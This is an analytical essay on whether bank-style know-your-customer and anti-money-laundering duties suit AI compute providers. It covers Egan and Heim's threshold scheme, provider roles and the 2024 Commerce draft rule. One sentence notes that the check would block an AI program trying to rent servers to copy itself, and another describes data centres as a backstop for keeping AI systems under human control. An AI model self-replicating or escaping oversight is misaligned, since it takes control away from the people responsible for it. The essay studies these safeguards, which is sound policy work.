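# Banks and compute providers as points of control: where the anti-money-laundering analogy breaks

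## How banks came to police their customers, and why cloud companies were asked to do the same

Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require banks to identify their customers, monitor transactions, keep records and report suspicions to the state. For a bank's purposes, money laundering covers almost any dealing with the proceeds of crime. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) cites an estimate by United Nations officials that it amounts to 2.1 to 4% of the world economy. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have proposed similar duties for *compute providers*, the firms that give others, or their own AI divisions, access to large amounts of *compute*. Compute is the computing power developers use to build and run AI models. The proposals borrow a banking term, the *know-your-customer (KYC) check*. In a KYC check, a firm establishes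 who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for, both before and during the business relationship.

American banks acquired their duties in stages. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made them keep records and report large cash transactions. Congress made money laundering a federal crime in 1986, and in 1992 it let the Treasury require banks to report suspicious transactions. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act required banks to verify the identity of new customers. Banks have had to identify the owners of corporate customers only since 2018, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's briefing *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). FinCEN is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that administers the regime. Other countries have comparable laws, based on the recommendations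 of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body.

### One company account, step by step

A hypothetical importer of machine parts, Marlow Components, wants to open an account at an American bank. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, the bank must obtain the company's name, business address and taxpayer identification number before opening the account, then verify them within a reasonable time. It can use certified articles of incorporation or a business licence, search a public database, or ask other banks for references. The bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, using procedures suited to its own size, customers and risks. It also checks the customer against government lists of known or suspected terrorists. For cases where it cannot form that belief, its written procedures must state when it will refuse an account, close an existing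 one, or report the customer. The bank keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

The bank still doesn't know who profits from Marlow. To find out, it must identify the *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control a company, whatever name is on the account. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* describes the rule as covering every individual who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. Suppose Ms Adler holds 40% of Marlow through a holding company that she alone owns, Mr Brandt holds 35% in his own name, and five employees hold 5% each. The bank must take the name, date of birth, address and identification number of Adler, Brandt and the managing director, who may own nothing. It can ignore the employees, and could also ignore an outside investor with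 24%.

The check is also less thorough than it sounds. The bank verifies that Ms Adler is who she claims to be, but it may rely on what Marlow tells it about who owns the shares, unless it knows something that casts reasonable doubt on the answer. Since February 2026, FinCEN has let banks skip the check when an existing customer opens another account, provided that no such doubt has arisen and the bank's own risk procedures do not require a new check. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed adding this exception to the rule.

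The bank then gives the client a risk rating. In the simplest version that Jensen and Iosifidis describe, the bank scores the client low, medium or high based on what it knows, and the score often determines how soon it checks the client's details again. Marlow pays German suppliers by bank transfer and handles almost no cash, so the bank rates it low risk.

Software then monitors the account. Traditional systems apply fixed if-then rules written by experts. Statistical systems use features of a transaction, such as its size and destination, to estimate the probability that it deserves a report, and raise an alarm when that probability reaches a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more launderers but also flags more honest customers. A bank officer reviews each alarm and either dismisses it or reports it to the authorities. Jensen and Iosifidis cite a finding that over 98% of alarms can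 be false.

Suppose that in its seventh month Marlow deposits $14,000 in cash. Because the sum exceeds $10,000, the bank must file a currency transaction report even if it suspects nothing, and filing one is not an accusation. FinCEN can change the threshold where it sees a particular danger. It has lowered it to $1,000 for currency exchanges, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*.

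A week later Marlow deposits $9,500 in cash on each of three successive days. Each deposit is below the reporting threshold, but together they look like *structuring*, which means splitting a large transaction to keep each part under such a threshold. Structuring is itself an offence in the United States, and the pattern gives the bank grounds for a *suspicious activity report*, a confidential report to the authorities that a customer's conduct may be criminal. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) puts the minimum for these reports at $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the case. Marlow's $28,500 exceeds both, though the Treasury is considering higher figures. Under the rules of the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, the bank has 30 calendar days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot yet identify a suspect. It must also telephone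 law enforcement at once if the offence is still going on. The bank may not tell Marlow about the report, and it will probably learn little about what became of it.

The law judges the bank mainly on whether it runs a proper programme: internal controls, independent testing, trained staff, a responsible officer and continuing checks on customers. It does not require the bank to catch every launderer. In an April 2026 proposal, described in National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, FinCEN acknowledged that no institution can detect and report all potentially illicit transactions.

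### Why the law leans on a bystander

If Marlow is laundering money, its bank did not commit the underlying crime and may know nothing about it, yet the bank pays for much of the detection. The standard account of when such an arrangement makes sense comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. His *Gatekeepers* (1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. He had mainly lawyers and accountants in mind. An auditor, for example, can stop a fraudulent share sale by refusing to sign the accounts.

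Kraakman set four conditions for imposing the duty, and each can fail separately. Zittrain (2006) quotes them in full in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*.

There must be "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter". If the threat of prison were enough to stop launderers, the state would not need banks to police their customers. But laundering has no direct victim to report it, so it can go undetected for longer than a crime like credit card fraud, and launderers are punished so rarely that the penalties deter few of them.

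There must also be "missing or inadequate private gatekeeping incentives". A bank that has to refund customers for card fraud will look for it without being told to. But a launderer's deposits are profitable for the bank until the police get involved, so it has little incentive to look for laundering on its own.

The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". This is probably the most demanding of the four conditions. One vigilant bank achieves little if Marlow can take its cash elsewhere, so the American rules cover casinos, insurers, securities brokers and money transmitters as well as banks.

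Finally, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper "to detect misconduct at reasonable cost". Kraakman included in that cost the harm to innocent third parties, such as the friction with honest clients that a duty to police creates. It is at best arguable that banks meet this condition, given their high proportion of false alarms.

Zittrain, a scholar of internet law, applied the framework to online services, and two of his cases show how a gatekeeping duty can go wrong. In 2005 the file-sharing company Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court over its users' copyright infringement. But the newest file-sharing programs often needed no central service that a court could shut down, so users could infringe copyright without a gatekeeper like Grokster. The judgment therefore had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software.

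The other case concerns what a firm chooses to know. In 1995 a New York court held Prodigy, an early online service, to the strict standard of a publisher for a defamatory message on one of its boards, because Prodigy screened what its users posted. Four years earlier, CompuServe had escaped liability because a court wrongly believed that it could not screen. The Prodigy court recognised that the company might respond by screening less. Congress overrode the decision in 1996, but any rule that makes firms liable because they monitor their users gives them a perverse incentive to monitor less.

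Gatekeepers also differ in how much they do. Zittrain, following Kraakman, distinguishes whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who turn away customers on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence its conduct. A bank acts as a bouncer when it refuses an account and as a whistleblower when it files a suspicious activity report. Its continuing checks on a business customer make it something of a chaperone. Filing a report does not in itself oblige the bank to close Marlow's account, so a bank that reports and keeps accepting deposits leaves prevention to the police.

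### How a developer rents compute

Imagine another invented company, Orrin Labs, that wants to build a large AI model. It needs thousands of AI accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic these models require. The chips have to sit in a data centre, a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them and connections fast enough for them to work together on one job. Data centres for advanced AI house tens of thousands of accelerators, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), and developers often rent because construction costs so much up front.

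They usually do so through *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it. Orrin signs a contract with a provider, opens an account, uploads its code and data over the internet and starts the job. The provider bills Orrin for the chips it uses and the hours they run. Orrin never takes possession of the hardware. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that this is an important difference from buying chips, because a government cannot recall a chip once an exporter has shipped it, whereas a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time.

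The largest providers are the *hyperscalers*, among them Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Providers and their customers are not always independent of each other. Google develops its own advanced models in its own data centres, and when Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was in partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues therefore count a firm as a compute provider even when its customer is another part of the same firm. Otherwise a developer could escape the rules by calling its usage internal. They exclude services that sell access to a ready-made model, because their customers don't control the hardware closely enough to build their own models.

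Orrin will use its chips for training and inference. In *training*, the chips process enormous amounts of text or images and repeatedly adjust the *model weights*, the numbers that determine the model's output. The finished model is a file of these numbers, which anyone with access to it can copy. *Inference* is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Training a large model occupies many linked chips for weeks or months. Inference consists of many small jobs, although together they may use as much compute as the training did.

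The usual measure of a job's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. (FLOP per second describes how fast a chip is; total FLOP describes how much work a job took.) A provider can estimate the total from its own billing records:

total FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × the chip's peak FLOP per second × the fraction of that peak actually achieved

If Orrin rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, the bill is for 21.6 million chip-hours, or about $43 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, running them all at full speed throughout would come to about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and if they achieve 40% of their peak, the total is about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The bill alone therefore gives an upper limit on the computation, and a closer figure requires an estimate of how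 hard the chips worked.

This conversion makes the comparison with banks tempting. A regulator could impose duties on providers for jobs above a certain number of operations, much as banks must file a currency report for cash transactions above $10,000, and providers already collect most of the necessary data to bill customers. The threshold is meant to single out *frontier models*, those at or near the most capable level of their time, because they have typically needed the most training compute. A fixed threshold would quickly become outdated, though. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that the compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010.

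### From bank accounts to cloud accounts

The banking model was first extended to cloud companies in response to computer crime. In January 2021 President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was aimed at hackers abroad who rented American servers, attacked from them and disappeared. AI later gave identity checks a second purpose. From October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips through the cloud, and no American rule in force required providers to find out who was renting. In 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for KYC-style techniques to make AI development more accountable. That October, Egan and Heim published a detailed research proposal for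 a US scheme, crediting Microsoft and other researchers with raising the idea earlier. Later that month President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers and for reports when they trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024.

Opinion on the comparison has since divided. Heim and colleagues, among others, think oversight is easier through compute providers than through banks, because frontier AI needs so much hardware that only a few large customers matter. Critics of the 2024 draft rule, many of them in the cloud industry, say bank-style identity checks do not suit cloud companies. Some sceptics argue that compute is too different from money for controls at the provider to work, however well a government designs the checks.

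## The view that compute providers are easier to oversee through than banks

Almost anyone can launder money through an ordinary bank account, but in 2023, when Egan and Heim published their scheme, training a frontier model required thousands of linked chips. Egan and Heim thought this made oversight through compute providers easier than oversight through banks, as did Heim and colleagues. Their argument has four premises.

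Few customers need that much compute. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) estimated that training a model with 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, would take at least 48,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators running for 60 days at 40% of their peak speed. Renting them at $5 per chip-hour would cost about $350 million. Heim and Egan estimated that fewer than a dozen organisations train models at anything like that scale.

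Heim and colleagues note that far fewer firms can offer a cluster, or set of linked chips, large enough for frontier training than can offer a bank account. Each of these firms typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator can reach many developers through one provider. A provider that builds a machine for one customer also already knows who is training on it. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper, describes a supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips that the company built in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use, and on which OpenAI developed GPT-4.

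Compute providers already measure use for billing, so they can estimate a customer's total FLOP without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and Egan conclude that controls at this level need not reduce customers' privacy. That seems right as long as the controls concern only how much compute a customer uses, but more doubtful once they concern what the compute is used for.

Finally, a provider can cut off access at any moment, whereas a chip exporter cannot and has little control over resale. A provider also has more time to act than a bank, because a suspicious transfer may take seconds while a frontier training run lasts weeks or months. A provider that becomes suspicious halfway through a run can still stop the customer from finishing the model on its hardware.

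If the premises hold, compute providers come closer than banks to meeting Kraakman's most demanding condition, that the gatekeeper can prevent the misconduct whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. Marlow could take its cash to another bank, but a developer refused by the few firms with large enough clusters would have to build its own data centre or look for computing power abroad.

### Egan and Heim's scheme, step by step

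The scheme starts with a threshold, the total FLOP above which a provider must check its customer. Egan and Heim first suggested the amount developers had used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models would have qualified, and since GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, their developers could bear the cost of complying. Two months later Egan and Heim accepted the executive order's threshold of 10^26, because it was above every existing model but would cover the next generation. The government would regularly review either threshold. It might lower the number if better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, or raise it if society became better at coping with such models.

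The provider then has to know when a customer is approaching the threshold. Large customers usually say in the contract how much compute they want, so the provider can run the checks before the job starts. For customers whose use grows unpredictably, the provider would keep a running total of chip-hours and set warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would end that customer's access.

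Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and Orrin Labs keeps its 10,000 chips running at 40% of peak after its original 90 days are up. It would pass the 50% mark on day 145, the 80% mark on day 232 and the threshold itself on day 290. The provider would have almost five months between the first warning and the deadline. If the provider instead assumed that the chips ran at full speed, it would calculate those dates as days 58, 93 and 116. A rule would have to specify which method to use, because Orrin's original 90-day contract would trigger the first warning if the provider assumed full speed, but not if it used the 40% rate.

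A customer's total compute use also overstates how much went into training its model. Egan and Heim note that a developer's experiments and refinements can bring its total to two to four times what training the model takes. A customer that has just reached the threshold may therefore have used only a quarter to half of that compute for training.

The identity check closely follows the one Marlow Components went through at its bank, but Orrin would also list its directors, senior managers and board members. The provider would also record each beneficial owner's nationality and any aliases, then check the answers against government registries at home and abroad. Egan and Heim expect this to be easy, since a company will already have most of the information ready for its bank. They also say that a provider that dealt only with genuine legal entities would turn away an AI program that tried to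 rent computers to copy itself onto them, a use for the check that no bank has needed.

Orrin would also say in general terms what it was using the chips for and name anyone it sublet them to. The provider would compare the stated purpose with what it could see from outside. If Orrin said it was running a finished model but the chips behaved as they do in training, the provider would have reason to ask questions.

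Next, the provider would compare Orrin with "high-risk" profiles defined by the government, and report a match. Some of the suggested criteria are familiar from banking, such as an unclear source of funds or a place on a sanctions list. Others come from export control, such as a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American firms may not sell certain goods without a licence. Directors with ties to a country of concern or large flows of data to one might also count. A customer could also match a profile by requesting much more compute than the leading models at the time had needed. Even a respectable company could match this last profile, because one purpose of the scheme is to warn the government of a sudden advance in AI, whoever is making it.

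As a last step, the government could direct a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. New export rules would also bar providers from selling above-threshold compute to organisations on the Entity List without a licence. Egan and Heim opposed a general ban on Chinese customers. They thought a ban would drive those customers to suppliers that the United States could not observe, and was unnecessary while American providers could cut them off later. Providers that ignored their duties would face substantial fines. This proposal drew on banking history. American banks widely neglected their reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

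### Why it should cost less than policing banks

Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Banks' duties cover every customer, but they think compute providers could avoid most of this expense because their customers fall into two groups. Nearly all use very little compute by frontier standards and will never come close to the threshold, while a few frontier developers use enormous amounts and will exceed it from the start. Almost no customers should fall between the two groups, because the compute that different AI systems need, and its cost, vary by orders of magnitude.

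Such a gap would make the scheme easier and cheaper to run. Most customers would never fill in a form, and there would be few borderline cases to dispute. A warning set at 50% of the threshold would cover hardly any more customers than one set at 80%. Large customers would be hard to overlook, since in 2023 anyone who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider, which would already be investigating whether they could pay. Even at $1 million each, a dozen full checks would cost $12 million in total, and each would add about 0.3% to the cost of a $350 million rental.

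With so few customers, a provider could also check each one more thoroughly than a bank could. Heim and colleagues suggest adopting the enhanced checks that banks reserve for their riskiest clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. Egan and Heim add that government investigators could examine individual companies directly.

This is the most attractive part of the case, but the two groups are a forecast. Egan and Heim inferred them from the cost and engineering of frontier models and did not count any provider's customers. The gap between the groups is also likely to fill if the threshold stays where it is. They expected the compute used in training to double every six to twelve months. After two years, a threshold set at the frontier would be between a quarter and a sixteenth of the new frontier, and many more developers would be near or above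 it. The government could limit the number of developers covered by raising the threshold, but it would then stop checking models that it had recently considered dangerous enough to check.

A developer could also escape oversight through structuring, by dividing its training among several providers so that each saw only a job below the threshold. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold were just above what existing models used, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Few providers have enough capacity, and dividing the work would slow it down.

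The argument is sound for a tenfold leap, but a developer that needed only one and a half times the threshold could stay under it at each of two providers. It could use them one after the other, training the model partway at the first and moving the unfinished weights to the second, which avoids having to link distant data centres. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the speed of a customer's cluster as well as the customer's total use. A provider can see on the first day that a cluster is fast enough for a frontier run, long before total use reaches the threshold.

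Providers would have to exchange information to catch a customer who was splitting its work among them, and competitors who share customer data may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim propose a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two firms find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. In their comment to the Commerce Department, they also asked for figures every six months on how much compute customers in each region were buying, including customers below the threshold. A sharp rise in small jobs from China, for example, might mean that developers there were splitting up large ones, or moving minor work to American clouds to free their own chips for training. Regional totals would take little work to collect, but by asking for them Egan and Heim concede that small customers can't be ignored altogether.

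### Securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues place the identity check within a wider set of duties, and assign compute providers four roles.

As *securers*, providers would protect the models on their machines from theft. They already lock their buildings, keep customers' jobs apart and defend their networks. According to the paper, these measures are probably enough to stop opportunistic attackers if the customer also looks after its own security, but not enough to stop hackers working for a state. The paper therefore proposes higher standards for any provider that can host frontier training. A bank's customer checks include no similar role. Marlow's bank checks Marlow because Marlow might be a criminal, while Orrin's provider would also protect Orrin, since a thief who copied its weights would have the finished model without renting the chips to train it.

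As *record keepers*, compute providers would retain information on who used how much compute. They would usually share it only when the law required, for example under a warrant. If a model later caused harm, investigators could use the records to trace who had built it. Governments could also use anonymous totals to track the growth of AI. This is the easiest role to introduce because providers already keep most of the records.

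As *verifiers*, providers would check what customers said about themselves and their work. Suppose Orrin told the government that it had trained several small models, none large enough to report. Its provider could compare that claim with the pattern of use on its chips. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably recognise large training jobs this way. But without seeing Orrin's code or data, the provider could not confirm which data Orrin had used or whether it had run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that special hardware will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but the technique was still unproven for this purpose in 2024.

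As *enforcers*, compute providers would refuse, slow down or suspend service. A provider might require proof that Orrin had notified the government before letting it start a large job. Providers already commonly close accounts, but they can't pick out one prohibited model among a customer's jobs without looking inside them, so an order against a single model might in practice mean cutting off the customer entirely.

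Heim and colleagues want verification and enforcement to be separate. A provider that discovers a violation might only report it, and the government would decide on a penalty. The government might also order a provider to suspend a customer based on police intelligence that the provider has never seen. Separating them limits how much a private company has to judge its own clients, but someone in government then has to be ready to make those judgements before the training run ends.

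### Who the customer is, or how much it uses

Microsoft had proposed its own version in May 2023, some months before Egan and Heim. It called the idea "KY3C", for knowing one's cloud, one's customer and one's content, and said it came from banking. The developer of a designated powerful model would have to know the cloud the model ran on. In sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with the customer, whether the model's developer, an application maker or the cloud operator, would have to know that customer. Labels would tell the public which content AI had produced.

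Microsoft thus treats the compute provider as one gatekeeper among several. This covers people whom Egan and Heim's scheme leaves out, such as those who misuse a chatbot but have never rented a chip. The company that sells access to the chatbot can identify them more easily than the data centre's owner can. Microsoft would also have AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids or water supplies, run only in licensed data centres. If a system's own safeguards failed, the data centre's operator would provide a second way to keep it under human control, whether or not the operator suspected the customer of anything.

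Kevin Xu defended the comparison with banks on more practical grounds in an essay on his blog Interconnected, written just before the 2023 executive order. He argued that if society has decided to regulate AI, it should adapt rules that already work elsewhere. The United States has more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of clouds that matter for AI. Banks are also among those clouds' most demanding clients, so the clouds are used to strict compliance. Xu thought customer checks would have stopped Chinese companies on the Entity List from renting the Nvidia chips that they could not buy. He also expected start-ups to benefit, since the large clouds would take over a burden that few start-ups could carry.

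His point about compliance is weaker than it looks. A cloud company that hosts a bank's audit software has learned what regulators demand of a bank's computers, but not necessarily how to tell an honest new customer from a front company. The experience does give it lawyers, auditors and record systems to build on.

Xu disagreed with Egan and Heim about the threshold. He argued that if the aim is to keep hostile organisations away from AI chips, the customer's identity is what matters. An American regulator would want to know if a terrorist group or a blacklisted Chinese company ran even a tiny job on an American cloud. He wanted cloud providers to constantly check their customers against the government's lists of sanctioned and restricted organisations. Because such organisations hide behind subsidiaries and shell companies, he also wanted an automatic report whenever a previously unknown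 customer began using AI chips.

They disagree because a threshold is meant to find the most powerful projects, whoever runs them, while Xu wants to find prohibited customers regardless of what they are doing. But Xu's method gives up much of the saving that the two groups were supposed to bring, because a provider would have to screen every customer who used AI chips. His automatic reports could also easily reproduce the false alarms that banks already struggle with, since legitimate start-ups often have no track record.

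Xu also worried that requiring customer checks, which Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted, would strengthen the largest cloud providers because new competitors would find the requirement harder to meet. He called this a classic case of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they regulate, and said he had no good solution. He still considered customer checks better than many alternatives.

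### What the scheme would miss

Perhaps the hardest limit Egan and Heim concede is that a provider can ask what a customer's compute is for but can seldom verify the answer. They note that cloud companies compete on privacy, and that some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. The provider would know that a customer was training something very large, but not whether the result would be a tutor or a weapon. A government could use that information to decide which companies to talk to, but not to detect a malicious project whose owners look respectable.

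A provider also learns a customer's total compute use only as it accumulates, so a customer who makes no commitment in advance may look ordinary for months. Egan and Heim's answer relied partly on the shortage of AI chips in 2023, which forced large customers to book ahead. That answer would be less convincing if chips were plentiful, although developers would still need large connected clusters that someone would have to arrange.

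Both papers also accept that control would weaken if a developer owned its data centre or could move its work to a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for companies that supply their own compute, because they would otherwise be reporting on themselves.

Even a provider that carried out its checks perfectly would miss some dangerous models, because they need so little compute. Egan and Heim cite existing models that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and others that help with cyberattacks. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would overwhelm the government with reports and burden thousands of harmless customers, so Egan and Heim leave these models to other safeguards, such as intelligence work on people likely to misuse them.

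## The view that bank-style identity checks do not suit cloud companies

Egan and Heim wanted compute providers to check perhaps a dozen customers. The US Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 would have required every American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider to identify its foreign customers, however little they rented. Most objections to bank-style checks in the cloud are to this broader proposal.

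### What the Commerce Department proposed

The draft carried out both presidential orders. Executive Order 13984 targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers. According to the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), these hackers can quickly replace one server with another, and some rent through foreign resellers, who may not record who their customers are. Executive Order 14110 added the reports on training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and called for foreign resellers to check identities too.

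The proposed rule, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would have required each provider to run a written customer identification programme. If a photographer in Lisbon wanted to rent a small American server for his website, even on a free trial, the provider would have to take his name, street address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and ask where he would use the service. Before opening the account, it would also have to verify his identity, from documents or by other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who he was. It would record the IP addresses from which he managed the account, and keep all this information for at least two years after he closed the account or last used it.

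For a company, the provider would also identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it. Marlow's bank uses the same 25% threshold and "reasonable belief" standard. But a bank identifies all its customers, whereas the draft exempted a customer if it and all its beneficial owners were American. Providers would have to use reasonable diligence to check any customer's claim to the exemption.

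Providers would also be responsible for their foreign resellers, which would need their own identification programmes. If a provider knew that a reseller had not corrected its failings, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Providers would certify their programmes to the department every year. The department could also order "special measures", banning or restricting accounts for a particular foreigner or for a whole country from which many attacks came.

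The AI part would have required a report whenever a provider knew that a deal with a foreign person could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The law firm DWT notes that the report would have included the customer's contact and payment details. The draft defined the models largely by what they might be able to do. It set no FLOP threshold and left the technical conditions for the department to publish later. According to DWT, a violation of any part of the rule could have cost a provider $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and wilful violators could have faced up to 20 years in prison.

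If Orrin Labs were wholly American-owned, the draft would not have applied to it. Its provider could have rented it 10,000 chips for 90 days without telling the government, while the photographer in Lisbon would have had to prove who he was.

### What became of the draft

The department took comments until 29 April 2024. In January 2025, before it had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the AI training reports and the identity checks by foreign resellers. The revocation did not affect Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed the day before he left office in 2021, so the department could still have gone ahead with the main identity checks.

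AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and the public record to December 2026 appears to contain neither a final version nor a formal withdrawal. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year names three main actions for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the draft. They concern copper tariffs, drones and export controls on AI. The rule is not among them, though that does not mean it has been withdrawn. The revocation affected the part of the draft that dealt with AI, but left a legal basis for the part that cloud companies had opposed most strongly.

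The government kept customer checks but moved them into export control. A January 2026 bureau rule, published in the Federal Register, allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

### Why the objectors expected the checks to fail

The objectors rely mainly on a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives who advise the White House. The committee concluded that identity checks under Executive Order 13984 "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of American infrastructure by malicious foreigners, and might cause friction with allies. The fullest statement of the objectors' case is in the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's comments (2024), which quote the report at length. The coalition represents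 cloud providers, web hosts, data centres and companies that register internet addresses, most of them small or medium-sized.

The simplest objection is that an identity check relies on information from the person it is meant to catch, and a hacker can supply someone else's. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says that hackers working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea take over legitimate accounts and so appear to be Americans, whom the draft exempted. The advisory committee also expected the checks to increase demand for stolen identities. Hackers might then hijack more accounts belonging to honest users, who would be worse off than before.

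Banks have this problem too, since launderers use front companies and borrowed names. A check can still be worthwhile if it makes each new account slower and more expensive to obtain, but the objectors do not estimate how large that effect would be. A false identity probably needs to last longer at a bank than at a cloud company, though, because a launderer needs an account that stays open while the money moves through it, whereas a hacker may need a server for only an afternoon. Voci cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to spread beyond the first computer they broke into, and that the fastest took two minutes.

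Another objection is that a provider can't exempt Americans until it knows who they are. The coalition points out that anyone on the internet might be foreign, so a provider that feared a $250,000 fine would ask every customer for identification. It would also have to ask American companies about their owners, which cloud providers rarely do. *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy*, from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), raises the same problem. CDT, a civil-liberties group, supported the rule's aim but wanted providers to collect less data and keep it for less time. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) adds that thousands of companies would hold names, addresses and card numbers that thieves could steal.

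This is probably the objectors' best point, because it follows from the wording of the draft and does not depend on predicting what criminals will do. The department tried to spare Americans from the checks, but this gave providers a reason to investigate them. Banks don't have this problem because they identify every customer, so they never have to sort customers by nationality before deciding whom to check.

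The coalition also complained that the draft covered far too many services. The department defined an IaaS product as one that provides computing resources on which the customer can run software that is "not predefined". In its commentary, the department included content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers, and proxy services, which pass on a user's internet traffic. The coalition replied that customers can't run their own programs on either, and that if storing a customer's files were enough, the rule would also cover email and family photo albums. The department did not seem to know how many companies it would be regulating. Its low estimate was 25, but elsewhere it started from about 1,800 telecommunications resellers. The coalition thought the best match was a census category with more than 17,000 businesses.

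The definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would cover photo albums only on its widest reading, and the department could have amended it to exclude them. But the Motion Picture Association had pushed for a broad definition in 2022, arguing that web hosting and the registration of internet addresses should count as IaaS. Film studios presumably hoped that the records would help them find pirates, which was not the purpose of the identity checks.

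Finally, the objectors said nobody had shown the checks would work. According to the coalition, three years after Executive Order 13984 there was still no reliable data on which services hackers used, how much harm they caused or how far identity checks would reduce it. The advisory committee had heard of no rigorous studies of ways to tell foreign abusers from domestic ones. The complaint is fair, because the department has to justify the cost of its rules. The coalition also thought the department's figure of $39 per check was far too low. But without studies, the committee's prediction that checks would fail is also only a judgement, and the objectors offered no studies of their preferred alternative.

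The Chamber went further and rejected the comparison with banks. Banks around the world verify customers under common standards, which governments developed through international agreements. Cloud companies have no such standards, and Voci says that foreign providers generally don't verify identity at all. A launderer turned away by an American bank will face similar checks at a German one, but a hacker can move to a foreign cloud that has none. Honest customers who value privacy could leave too. This difference is real, so identity checks by American clouds alone would fail Kraakman's condition that the wrongdoer should have nowhere else to go.

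Many of the objectors had money at stake. The coalition's members would have had to pay for the checks, and the Chamber's members include global cloud companies. Both also signed a joint letter from eleven trade associations, published by one of them, CCIA (2024), so the three documents are not independent. The objections may still be right, but some are easier to verify than others. CDT, which does not sell cloud services, supports the complaint about checking Americans, and anyone can test that complaint against the text of the draft. The claim that checks would not stop hackers is harder for outsiders to verify and relies more on the industry's word.

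### Watching behaviour instead of papers

The draft already included the objectors' alternative. A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran an *abuse-deterrence programme* to look for signs of an attack in customers' activity. The provider would first draw up a list of "red flags", based on past incidents, known weaknesses and warnings from others. It would then watch its accounts for them and decide how to respond. It might contact the customer, suspend the account, notify the police or conclude that nothing was wrong. A senior manager or the board would have to approve the programme, and the provider would have to keep the list up to date.

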